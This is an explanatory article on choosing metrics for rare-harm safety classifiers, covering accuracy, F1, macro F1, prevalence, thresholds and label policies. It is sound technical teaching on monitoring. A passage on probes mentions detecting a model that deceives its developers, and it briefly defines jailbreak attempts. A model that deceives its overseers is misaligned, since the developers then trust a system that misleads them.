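# Choosing evaluation metrics for imbalanced safety classification tasks in language models

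## How safety classifiers are scored, and why accuracy misleads when harm is rare

A safety classifier for a language model is a program that sorts material into harmful and harmless. It may read a user's prompt, the model's response, a whole conversation, or the model's internal activity. Assigning a harm-related label to any of these is a safety classification task. The model's operators use the labels to block a request, stop a response partway through, or send a logged conversation to a human reviewer.

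Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iris Content Guard* that, for teams reviewing chat logs, a missed violation leaves harmful content undetected and a false alarm uses up a reviewer's time. When the classifier blocks traffic, a false alarm stops a user's legitimate question from being answered. Harm is also rare in ordinary use. Because of this class imbalance, a large difference in how often the classes occur, a useless classifier can score higher than a useful one on metrics such as accuracy.

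### Three kinds of safety classifier

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label content as safe or unsafe. Some, such as Llama Guard, come with a list of harm categories, while newer ones, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, follow a policy that the operator writes into the prompt.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model produces these numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) call such probes a standard tool for monitoring models in real time.

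A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that people can interpret each feature as a concept. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) uses an SAE that turns 4,096 activation values into 16,384 possible features and keeps 128 active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on SAE features for safety-critical tasks.

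### The confusion matrix

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages and 100 of them are harmful. The harmful class is the one to detect, so it is the positive class, however odd the word sounds here. Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of cases that truly belong to the positive class, in this example 1%. (Usage varies: Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, uses "prevalence" for the number of such cases and not for their share.)

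A message is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often each one occurs.

| | Truly harmful (100) | Truly harmless (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Passed | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN), a correct pass |

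Most of the metrics in this field are ratios of these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

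Recall and FPR each use counts from only one column of the table. Precision uses the top row, which includes both columns, so it can change with the share of harmless messages even when recall and FPR stay the same.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives, so thousands of correctly passed messages cannot inflate the score. This is one reason F1 is a common headline figure. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its guardrail's advantage as a 22% gain in average F1. Each class has its own F1, and macro F1 is the average across classes.

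### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that labels every message "safe" has an accuracy of 99%, because it is right about the 9,900 harmless ones. But its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is zero.

The reason is visible once accuracy is split by class:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)

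When 1% of examples are harmful, raising recall from 0% to 100% increases accuracy by only one percentage point. Lowering the false positive rate by about one point has the same effect. Opitz makes the general point that accuracy estimates the probability of a correct prediction in one particular data set, and is therefore strictly tied to that data set's class shares.

The same thing happens with real detectors. The test split of ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts to chatbots, holds 4,721 benign prompts and 362 toxic ones, so always answering "safe" would be 92.9% accurate. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reports a best accuracy of 95.5% for Llama Guard on this benchmark, less than three points higher. The paper also reports recall at several thresholds, where a threshold is the score above which the classifier flags a prompt. At a false positive rate of 1%,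 Llama Guard caught 49.7% of the toxic prompts, which works out to an accuracy of 95.5%. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 90.9%, but accuracy works out to 90.1%, lower than always answering "safe". Choosing the threshold by accuracy would therefore favor a detector that misses about half the toxic prompts.

That may still be the right setting. The more sensitive one flags about 472 benign prompts to catch 329 toxic ones, and Hu and colleagues consider even a 5% false positive rate unacceptable for a provider. They think a provider would tolerate something closer to 0.1%, and at that rate Llama Guard caught only 5.25% of toxic prompts. But the case for the less sensitive setting depends on how much harm false alarms do, which accuracy does not measure.

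In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) cite a review of 517 papers on imbalanced classification. Of these, 201 used accuracy, although their authors all knew the data were imbalanced. Brabec and Machlica also found several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always predicting the majority class.

Accuracy can also mislead in work on AI agents, models that take actions as well as write text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could forecast whether an agent's present or later actions would break a safety rule. Because most of the recorded actions were harmless, accuracy could stay fairly high while the forecasts missed a substantial part of the risky cases.

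Relying on accuracy can also lead to bad design decisions. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compared safety classifiers that write out their reasoning before the verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. A team that looked only at accuracy would have used more computation and, at that false positive rate, missed more unsafe texts.

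### Choosing between two classifiers

Ruling out accuracy does not settle which classifier to use. Here are two candidates for the 10,000 messages, next to the one that always answers "safe":

| | A | B | Always "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| Misses | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 40 | 300 | 0 |
| Correct passes | 9,860 | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.23 | undefined |
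| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| FPR | 0.4% | 3.0% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 96.9% | 99.0% |

B catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages, yet it has the lowest accuracy, lower even than a classifier that does nothing. F1 at least ranks the do-nothing classifier last, and it scores A far above B. But F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight, which few operators would do.

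B catches 30 more harmful messages than A but raises 260 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss has weight m and a false alarm has weight f, A's errors total 40m + 40f and B's total 10m + 300f. B is better when 30m exceeds 260f, that is, when a miss is more than about 8.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If the messages are requests for help with a weapon and a false alarm takes one minute of a reviewer's time, B is clearly better. If the harm is mild rudeness and every false alarm cuts off a paying customer, A is better. If a miss is less than two thirds as bad as a false alarm, the operator should switch the classifier off, because the total for missing all 100 harmful messages, 100m, is then less than 40m + 40f.

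Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such a reversal when they prompted two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Flash missed fewer of the short attack prompts (8.6% against 16.0%) but flagged more of the short harmless security questions that resemble attacks (14.1% against 6.7%). The researchers compared classifiers by a weighted average of their error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 2 for false alarms on the harmless look-alikes and 5 for misses. Flash did better with these weights, with a weighted error of 2.04% against 2.21%. When misses had a weight of 1, the same answers put Pro ahead, at 0.94% against 1.32%. The researchers had started with the weight of 1 and raised it because the resulting miss rates were extremely high. That was a judgement about how much misses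 matter, and they published both sets of results so readers with other priorities can compare them.

Two classifiers with the same F1 may perform very differently in use. Ovalle and colleagues' guard model had an F1 score of 88.8% on harmful requests, and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the guard model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The second comparison is the relevant one for a team with a fixed number of reviewers.

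### Imbalance in training data, test data and real traffic

"The data are imbalanced" can refer to three different collections of messages, and what is sensible for one can be a mistake for another.

Developers often choose the share of harmful examples in training data, since a classifier needs enough of them to learn from. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 52,387 conversations, 46% of which contain something harmful. They labelled the conversations in smaller chunks, only 22% of which are harmful. During training they gave harmful and harmless chunks equal total weight, so the training data was in effect 50% harmful. A score of 0.5 from a probe trained this way therefore does not mean a 50% chance of harm in traffic where one message in a hundred is harmful.

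Test data need more care because their class balance directly affects some metrics. According to *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021), a classifier that always answers "safe" has an accuracy of about 0.5 on balanced data and 0.99 in a population with one positive case in a hundred. Recall and FPR do not depend on prevalence, but precision does, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) explains. F1 also depends on prevalence because it is calculated partly from precision. For this reason, Brabec and Machlica accept discarding part of the majority class in training but object to it in testing.

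Suppose a tester in the running example keeps all 100 harmful messages but only a random 100 of the harmless ones. B's false positive rate of 3% now produces about three false alarms instead of 300, so its precision rises from 0.23 to 0.97 and its F1 from 0.37 to 0.93. A's F1 rises only to 0.75, because A still misses 40 harmful messages. B now clearly beats A, although only the number of harmless messages in the test has changed.

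Ovalle and colleagues report a milder version of this reversal. They scored several models on public benchmarks, once with the original class proportions and once after duplicating randomly chosen cases from the smaller class until the two classes were equal in size. The best general-purpose reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than their guard model on the original benchmarks, but their guard model ranked first on the balanced ones.

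The third collection, real traffic, usually contains the least harm. Estimates vary with the service and the definition of harm. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that 2.9% of user messages are toxic in its own collection of chatbot conversations, and cites 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 6.05% for WildChat, two older collections. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses roughly 8% malicious queries. The figures are far smaller for narrow and severe harms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a system for detecting requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Anthropic's production traffic, and it flagged 0.05%. A flag rate differs from prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses, but it gives a sense of scale. For comparison, A flags 1% of the messages in the example and B flags 3.9%.

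Test sets rarely contain so little harm, even when they come from real conversations. Hu and colleagues built a test set from LMSYS-Chat-1M by grouping similar prompts and labelling the rest by hand. In their set, 26% of prompts are toxic, while an automatic filter flagged 3.08% of the whole collection. Part of the gap may come from the different ways of labelling. Harm is even more common in Alfano and colleagues' test conversations, 45% of which contain it. Recall and FPR would be the same in real traffic if it contained the same kinds of harmful and harmless messages as the test set, only in different proportions. But Ovalle and colleagues warn that FPR in production may differ from FPR on their benchmark, and they advise teams to set thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

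## Deciding which tasks are safety-critical and what counts as a positive

How harmful a missed positive is and how common positives are both depend on what the classifier is for and what its developers count as harmful. These decisions come before the choice of metric, but papers on language models often call a task "safety-critical" without specifying either.

### Two meanings of "safety-critical"

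In engineering, a system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or cause serious damage. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act uses a related term, "safety component", which *Article 3* defines as a part of a product or AI system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added the wording about purpose in July 2026, because lawmakers thought the earlier definition risked drawing too many systems into the Act's high-risk class. A system that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

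By this standard, a detector that directs suicidal users to a crisis line has a good claim to the term, and a filter for insults on a forum has a weak one. (Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover either is a separate legal question.)

Researchers working on language models use "safety-critical" much more loosely, often meaning only that the label has something to do with harm. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for guard models that covers eight "safety-critical domains", including education, where the risks include academic dishonesty. Gallifant and colleagues use the phrase, without defining it, for a set of tasks that includes sorting election questions.

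The loose sense hides differences in severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, compared 210 safety benchmarks with the practice of safety engineers, who treat risk as severity times likelihood. They found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Classifiers have the same problem if every positive counts equally, because missing an insult then counts as much as missing a request for a nerve agent.

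### Who acts on the label, and what errors cost

Much of the data for detecting toxicity and hate comes from public discussion. The Jigsaw data set contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and CivilComments contains comments from news sites. In these settings, a moderator or an automatic filter hides the comments that the classifier flags. A toxic comment that the classifier misses stays visible until somebody reports it, while a false alarm hides a harmless comment. In a chatbot, the toxic text is often the user's own prompt, which nobody else reads, so a miss does little harm unless the model responds with toxic text of its own.

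*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a guard model built for Taiwan. The annotators separated prompts the system should block from merely sensitive ones, which they left for the chatbot to handle. In the researchers' experience running such systems, false alarms can substantially worsen the service for users and raise maintenance costs.

A harmful request asks for something dangerous or illegal, and a jailbreak attempt is a prompt written to make the model ignore its rules. The operator's software blocks a flagged prompt or shows a warning. The model may still refuse a prompt that the classifier misses, so a miss does not necessarily cause harm, but a false alarm that blocks a prompt always leaves someone without an answer.

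Many data sets put toxic prompts and jailbreak attempts in one "unsafe" class, although a classifier can detect one well and the other badly. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels jailbreak attempts separately and compares versions of the same small language model trained on several toxicity data sets. The version trained on Jigsaw comments caught 19.0% of ToxicChat's toxic prompts and 4.7% of its jailbreak attempts. The version trained on ToxiGen caught 61.3% of the toxic prompts and 80.0% of the jailbreak attempts, but only a fifth of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

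Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons is the family of tasks that could cause the most harm. Nobody can withdraw a working answer once an attacker has it, and the victims are third parties. In the system that Kramár and colleagues describe, a probe score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure instead of the normal answer, and uncertain cases can go to a larger model to be classified again. False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers' prompts closely resemble those of people defending their own networks, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

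The researchers gave the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. Because these weights apply to error rates and harmless requests far outnumber attacks, one miss can count for more than one false alarm despite the lower weight. If 1% of requests were attacks, one miss would be about ten times as bad as one false alarm. At 0.1%, it would be about a hundred times as bad.

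For signs of self-harm, catching cases matters even more relative to avoiding false alarms, because a miss can end in a death. A false alarm may produce an unneeded hotline number, which can annoy or embarrass a user but rarely does more. OpenAI accepts some false positives to achieve useful recall. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained its model to guide people in distress towards professional care, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and moved some sensitive conversations to safer models. In another post, OpenAI reported that its blocking had sometimes failed, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was.

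The positive class can also be something the model does. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to detect faulty tool calls. A tool call is an instruction that a model sends to other software. They distinguished six kinds of error. Ordinary software can catch some of them, such as a call that it cannot parse. A plausible but wrong value is harder to catch, because the call looks normal and standard logs may not record a problem. An operator could hold each flagged call until someone has checked it, in which case a false alarm delays a correct call. The harm from a miss depends on the tool. A wrong amount in a bank transfer is much more serious than a wrong city in a weather lookup.

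Deception is harder to label than a faulty call because a false statement is deceptive only if the model has information that contradicts it, and an honest mistake may read the same. For this task, the developers act on the label, and a missed case leaves them trusting a model that misleads them.

### A working test

When choosing a metric, it helps to call a task safety-critical if the label triggers an action and a miss is harmful or hard to reverse. This definition is broader than the engineering sense, since the harm need not be an injury, and narrower than the usual sense in papers. It also depends on how the labels are used, so the same data set can qualify in one product but not in another.

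Detecting election questions is safety-critical if a chatbot uses the label to send voters to official information and the model sometimes gives the wrong polling date without it. A miss can then make someone lose their chance to vote, which can't be undone after the polls close. The same task is not safety-critical if a researcher uses the label to count topics in old chat logs, because a slightly wrong count harms no one. It is also not safety-critical if the label triggers a banner above an answer that is nearly always right, because the label leads to an action but a miss does little harm.

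Whether a task is safety-critical also depends on its use when the task is predicting if a model's answer is correct, which Gallifant and colleagues studied too. For trivia questions, an error affects only quality, but the task becomes safety-critical if the answer is a drug dose and the prediction determines whether a pharmacist checks it. Faulty tool calls are a special case of incorrect answers in which the answer takes effect directly.

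Because the test is applied to one miss at a time, it underrates harms that add up. A single missed insult is minor, but three hundred in a week are a serious problem for the person who receives them. An operator who cares about this should score the harm to each person rather than each comment. False alarms can also be harmful in a task that fails the test. For example, a rudeness filter that suspends accounts can do more damage through its false alarms than through its misses.

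### How common the positives are

Published prevalence figures vary by a factor of more than 100. The table includes CivilComments. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) gives the counts for its validation set.

| Source | Data and unit | Positive class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* | CivilComments, comments | toxic | 7.9% |
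| | | threat | 0.23% |
| Lin and colleagues | ToxicChat, first prompts | toxic | 7.10% |
| | | jailbreak attempt | 1.75% |
| Chu and colleagues | finished data set, prompts | unsafe | 7.18% |
| | chat logs only, unique prompts | unsafe | at least 0.23% |
| Yu and colleagues | WildChat, user queries | sexual content | 5.93% |
| | | violence or extremism | 0.79% |
| | | hate or toxicity | 0.14% |
| | | self-harm | 0.05% |
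| OpenAI | ChatGPT, users active in a week | explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| | ChatGPT, messages | explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |

Chu and colleagues' 7.18% is a result of how they assembled their data, although they describe it as the natural distribution of real conversations. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 633 came from a language model they had instructed to turn harmless prompts into unsafe ones, 621 were post titles from a Taiwanese discussion board, and only 48 came from real conversations with a chatbot. The figure is therefore not independent confirmation of ToxicChat's 7.10%, even though the two are close.

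The annotators found only those 48 unsafe prompts among the 930 candidates that automatic filters had picked from 21,012 unique prompts. The filters probably missed some, so 0.23% is a minimum. Even if they missed four out of every five unsafe prompts, the share would be only about 1.1%. The researchers then raised the unsafe share to 20% in the test set.

ToxicChat's own figure is more likely to reflect real use, at least of one service, because it comes from a random sample of first prompts to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna during two weeks in spring 2023. A trial round of 720 prompts gave a similar figure, 7.22%. Lin and colleagues caution that people may use larger services such as ChatGPT differently.

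In the WildChat breakdown, sexual content makes up 5.93% of queries, and the other three categories add up to about 1%. A service that allows sexual fiction would therefore have a much rarer positive class than one that forbids it, even with the same users.

OpenAI's suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while its figure for messages also counts implicit ones. Shares of users also tend to be higher than shares of messages, because a user counts after a single qualifying conversation in a week. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, for example, OpenAI reports 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly. At the suicide figure of 0.05% of messages, the 10,000 messages in the running example would contain five positives, not 100.

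### Moving the line between harmful and harmless

Even annotators who make no mistakes need a rule for borderline cases, and the rule can change a score more than the choice of model does. Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether "controversial" counts as a positive. In the Qwen team's own tests (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025), counting controversial cases as safe instead of unsafe raised the largest model's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat prompts but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on the Aegis prompts.

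The report's headline average for that model, 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks, uses whichever setting did better on each benchmark. With either setting held fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B (a guard model, not Kang and colleagues' benchmark). Choosing the better setting for each benchmark favours Qwen3Guard, because the competing models had no such choice. There is still a case for the method, since an operator would also choose the setting that suits its own policy.

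Qwen3Guard outputs the category of harm, so an operator could treat controversial self-harm content as a positive and controversial political content as a negative. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a rival system, therefore goes too far in objecting that Qwen3Guard's strict/loose switch rules out separate policies for separate categories. Its objection that the switch offers no gradual adjustment is stronger.

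*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) describes how up to ten annotators rated each comment in CivilComments, with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more making it a positive. The score is the share of annotators who considered the comment toxic, so the cut-off measures agreement rather than severity. A veiled death threat that only four in ten annotators recognise is therefore a negative, while a comment that everyone finds mildly toxic is a positive.

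Grading severity also requires judgement. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) turned Jigsaw's six labels into a single score by adding up weights, including 8 for a threat, 6 for an insult, 5 for obscenity and 4 for general toxicity. A toxic, obscene insult therefore scores 15 and a toxic threat scores 12, though few moderators would deal with the insult first.

#### Rare labels inside a common one

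In the Jigsaw and CivilComments data sets, one comment can carry several labels, and some of the labels are very rare. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts 21,384 toxic comments in the Jigsaw set and 689 threats, which are about 0.3% of the set's roughly 230,000 comments. The study merged all six labels into one positive class, which is reasonable for detecting abuse in general but bad for detecting threats. In the CivilComments validation set, 224 of the 7,671 toxic comments are threats. A classifier could miss all of them and still have 97% recall for toxicity.

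Keeping the labels separate also has a drawback, because each label then needs enough examples. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) uses 1,500 Jigsaw comments for testing. At the usual rate of threats, four or five of those comments would be threats, which is too few to measure with much confidence how well a model finds them.

Labels can also separate cases that need different responses. OpenAI tests "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions" separately. A model should offer support to someone who describes a wish to die, and should also withhold the method from someone who asks for one.

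#### Whose policy?

Whether an example counts as a positive depends on the policy being applied. Kang and colleagues extracted over 400 risk categories from more than 150 policies written by companies, regulators and professional bodies. They point out that a "privacy violation" means something different on social media than in a personnel department. On their benchmark, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 65.9 for online communities and 6.0 for rules based on the EU's data protection law. The low score probably reflects which violations the model's developers designed it to detect, more than an inability to recognise the cases.

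Policies also differ between places that share a language. Chu and colleagues note that a prompt about same-sex marriage may deserve different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although Mandarin is spoken in both. When they tested Qwen3Guard with controversial cases counted as unsafe, it raised 21 false alarms, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Under a stricter policy on political speech, those 18 flags could have been correct.

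### Messages, conversations and users

The unit of classification is the text that receives one label. Lin and colleagues labelled only the first prompt of each conversation, which leaves out any attack that builds up over several turns. Kang and colleagues include conversations where the user's intention emerges gradually, so no single message has to be harmful. A prompt and its response can also need different labels. If a user asks for bomb-making instructions and the model refuses, the prompt is a positive and the response is a negative.

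Changing the unit changes both the prevalence and the error rates. Suppose the 10,000 messages in the running example, of which 100 (1%) are harmful, form 1,000 conversations of ten messages each. If each harmful message is in a different conversation, 10% of conversations are positive. If 20 conversations contain five harmful messages each, 2% are positive.

Classifier A caught 60 of the harmful messages and raised 40 false alarms. In the concentrated case, its metrics change if the same flags are scored by conversation, with a conversation counted as flagged when any message in it is flagged. If A caught three of the five harmful messages in each of the 20 harmful conversations, it finds all 20, and its recall rises from 0.60 to 1.0. But if the 40 false alarms fall in 40 different harmless conversations, the false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 4.1% (40 of 980), and precision drops from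 0.60 to 0.33.

The right unit to score is the one the operator acts on. A filter that stops individual replies needs scores for replies, a reviewer who opens whole conversations needs scores for conversations, and a team that suspends accounts needs scores for users. For some harms, a single conversation is too small a unit. OpenAI has worked on recognising patterns of harmful intent across conversations that may each look harmless alone.

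## Macro F1 and its alternatives

Once an operator has decided what counts as harmful and whether to score messages, conversations or users, they can record the results in a confusion matrix. Researchers usually reduce that matrix to a single number to rank classifiers. One such number is the F1 of the harmful class, which leaves out the harmless messages that the classifier correctly passed. Other metrics include both classes, and in the running example A scores higher on some of them and B on others.

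### The formulas, with A and B scored

Every class has its own precision, recall and F1. Scoring the safe class means treating it as the positive class. A correctly passed message is then a true positive, and a missed harmful message is a false positive, because the classifier wrongly labelled it safe.

- Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes. With two classes it is (harmful F1 + safe F1) / 2.
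- Weighted F1 is a mean in which each class counts in proportion to its size: prevalence × harmful F1 + (1 − prevalence) × safe F1.
- Micro F1 uses totals over all classes: 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), where Σ stands for the sum over classes.
- Balanced accuracy, or macro recall, is the unweighted mean of the recall of each class. With two classes it is (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between predicted and true labels: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a classifier that is always wrong.
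- Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). Here "chance" is the accuracy to expect from handing out the same number of flags at random, which is prevalence × flag rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − flag rate).

Micro F1 equals accuracy when each case has exactly one label, as in a two-class task. Every mistake is then a false positive for the class the classifier chose and a miss for the true class. Total false positives and total misses therefore both equal the number of mistakes, and the F1 formula reduces to correct labels divided by all labels.

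| | Always "safe" | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful F1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.367 |
| Safe F1 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Macro F1 | 0.497 | 0.798 | 0.676 |
| Micro F1 (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.969 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.985 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.935 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.596 | 0.447 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.596 | 0.357 |

A leads on every row except balanced accuracy, where B is far ahead. (A's macro F1 matches its balanced accuracy, and its MCC matches its kappa, only because A happens to flag exactly as many messages as are harmful.)

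Weighted F1 is a poor metric here because 99% of the weight goes to the safe class. Like accuracy, it ranks the classifier that flags nothing above B. Opitz found no clear reason to choose it over accuracy.

The MCC of the always-"safe" classifier is strictly 0/0. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) replaced the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and showed that MCC then tends to 0, the value in the table.

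### How macro F1 became the usual choice

Macro F1 spread through research on offensive language partly because of shared tasks, competitions in which many teams build systems for the same data. One of the largest was OffensEval. Its organisers collected about 14,000 English tweets for the first round, and 115 teams submitted results (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019, *SemEval-2019 Task 6*). The organisers chose macro F1 for all three sub-tasks because the classes were strongly imbalanced.

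The choice worked as intended in sub-task B, where systems had to separate targeted insults from untargeted swearing. The test set held 213 targeted tweets and 27 untargeted ones. Labelling every tweet a targeted insult gives an accuracy of 0.89 but a macro F1 of only 0.47. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) reports that one of the Duluth team's systems had an accuracy of 0.88 and a macro F1 of 0.60. Accuracy would have ranked this system below labelling every tweet a targeted insult, even though the system could partly tell the two classes apart. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so a system that ignores one of them scores zero on that class and at most 0.5 overall, however small the class is.

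The rare class in sub-task B was the milder one, though. Macro F1 gives small classes as much weight as large ones, whether or not they are the most harmful.

*SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) describes the second round, which kept the metric and added Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish. In the English task of detecting offensive tweets, the best team scored 0.920 and the top 59 entries were within two points of each other. Always answering "not offensive" scored 0.419. The only team below that scored 0.073, and the organisers suspected it had accidentally swapped its labels.

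Offensive posts made up between 12% and 28% of the test sets in that round. Harm is often far rarer in real chatbot traffic, where macro F1 behaves differently.

By 2024, researchers could justify using macro F1 by convention alone. In *A Study of the Class Imbalance Problem in Abusive Language Detection*, Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2024) compared ways of training abuse detectors on eight imbalanced data sets. They chose macro F1 because it is "frequently used" for such data.

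### Half of the score is almost fixed

When harm is rare, nearly any sensible classifier has a safe-class F1 close to 1. All three classifiers in the table are between 0.984 and 0.996. Macro F1 is then approximately

(1 + harmful F1) / 2

so A's respectable-looking 0.80 stands for a harmful-class F1 of 0.60. The useful part of the scale starts near 0.5, and every improvement on the harmful class appears at half its size.

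A reader who has only the macro F1 can use it to estimate the F1 for the harmful class. Harmful F1 is at least 2 × macro F1 − 1, and this bound gets closer to the true value as harm becomes rarer. One of Zhang and colleagues' models had a macro F1 of 78.7 (out of 100) on the validation set of a collection in which 8% of comments were toxic. The formula gives at least 57.4 for the toxic class. The true figure was 60.7, compared with 96.8 for the non-toxic class. On tweets about the 2020 US election, a model trained with too little weight on the hateful class had a macro F1 of 57.9 but an F1 of only 21.5 for hateful tweets.

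With more than two classes, several easy classes can inflate macro F1 at once. Zhang and colleagues' standard model had a macro F1 of 74.7 on tweets labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "neither", with F1 scores of 40.5 for hate speech, 94.5 for offensive tweets and 89.1 for the rest. Adding training examples with words from a list of abusive terms raised the hate speech score by 3.6 points, but macro F1 by only 1.4.

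Macro F1 can also reward progress on a class that the operator cares little about. The researchers also used a data set of tweets with four classes (normal, spam, abusive and hateful), and tried several values of a setting that controls how much weight training gives to examples the model gets wrong. The value with the highest macro F1, 62.5, had an F1 of 54.3 for spam and 32.0 for hateful tweets. A neighbouring value had a macro F1 of 62.3, with 52.5 for spam and 33.3 for hateful tweets. Choosing by macro F1 therefore favours the model that is better at detecting spam and worse at detecting hateful tweets. The gaps are small enough to be noise, but the choice would be the same if they were real.

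### When one text can carry several labels

In a multi-label task, the classifier decides separately whether each label applies. The Jigsaw comments have six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Macro F1 is then normally the mean of six F1 scores, each for the presence of one label. The mean no longer includes a high score for the safe class, so a classifier that never flags anything scores 0 instead of 0.497. A multi-label macro F1 of 0.60 and a two-class macro F1 of 0.60 are therefore very different results.

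A drawback of macro F1 is that a very rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose a test set with six labels contains only five threats. A classifier that finds four of them and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 0.80 for threats. If it finds only one, still with one false alarm, its F1 is 0.29. Missing those three additional comments lowers macro F1 by almost nine points, even if the scores on the other five labels stay the same.

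Micro F1 has the opposite problem. It pools the counts of all labels, so the common labels dominate it. This is true even in a multi-label task, where micro F1 no longer equals accuracy because a model can miss one label without wrongly adding another. If the pooled counts are 400 true positives and 200 errors, micro F1 is 0.80, and missing those three threats lowers it by less than 0.005. Micro F1 can therefore hide poor performance on threats, while a few lucky predictions on threats can make a model look skilled in macro F1. Reporting the F1 for threats with the number of threats in the test set avoids both problems.

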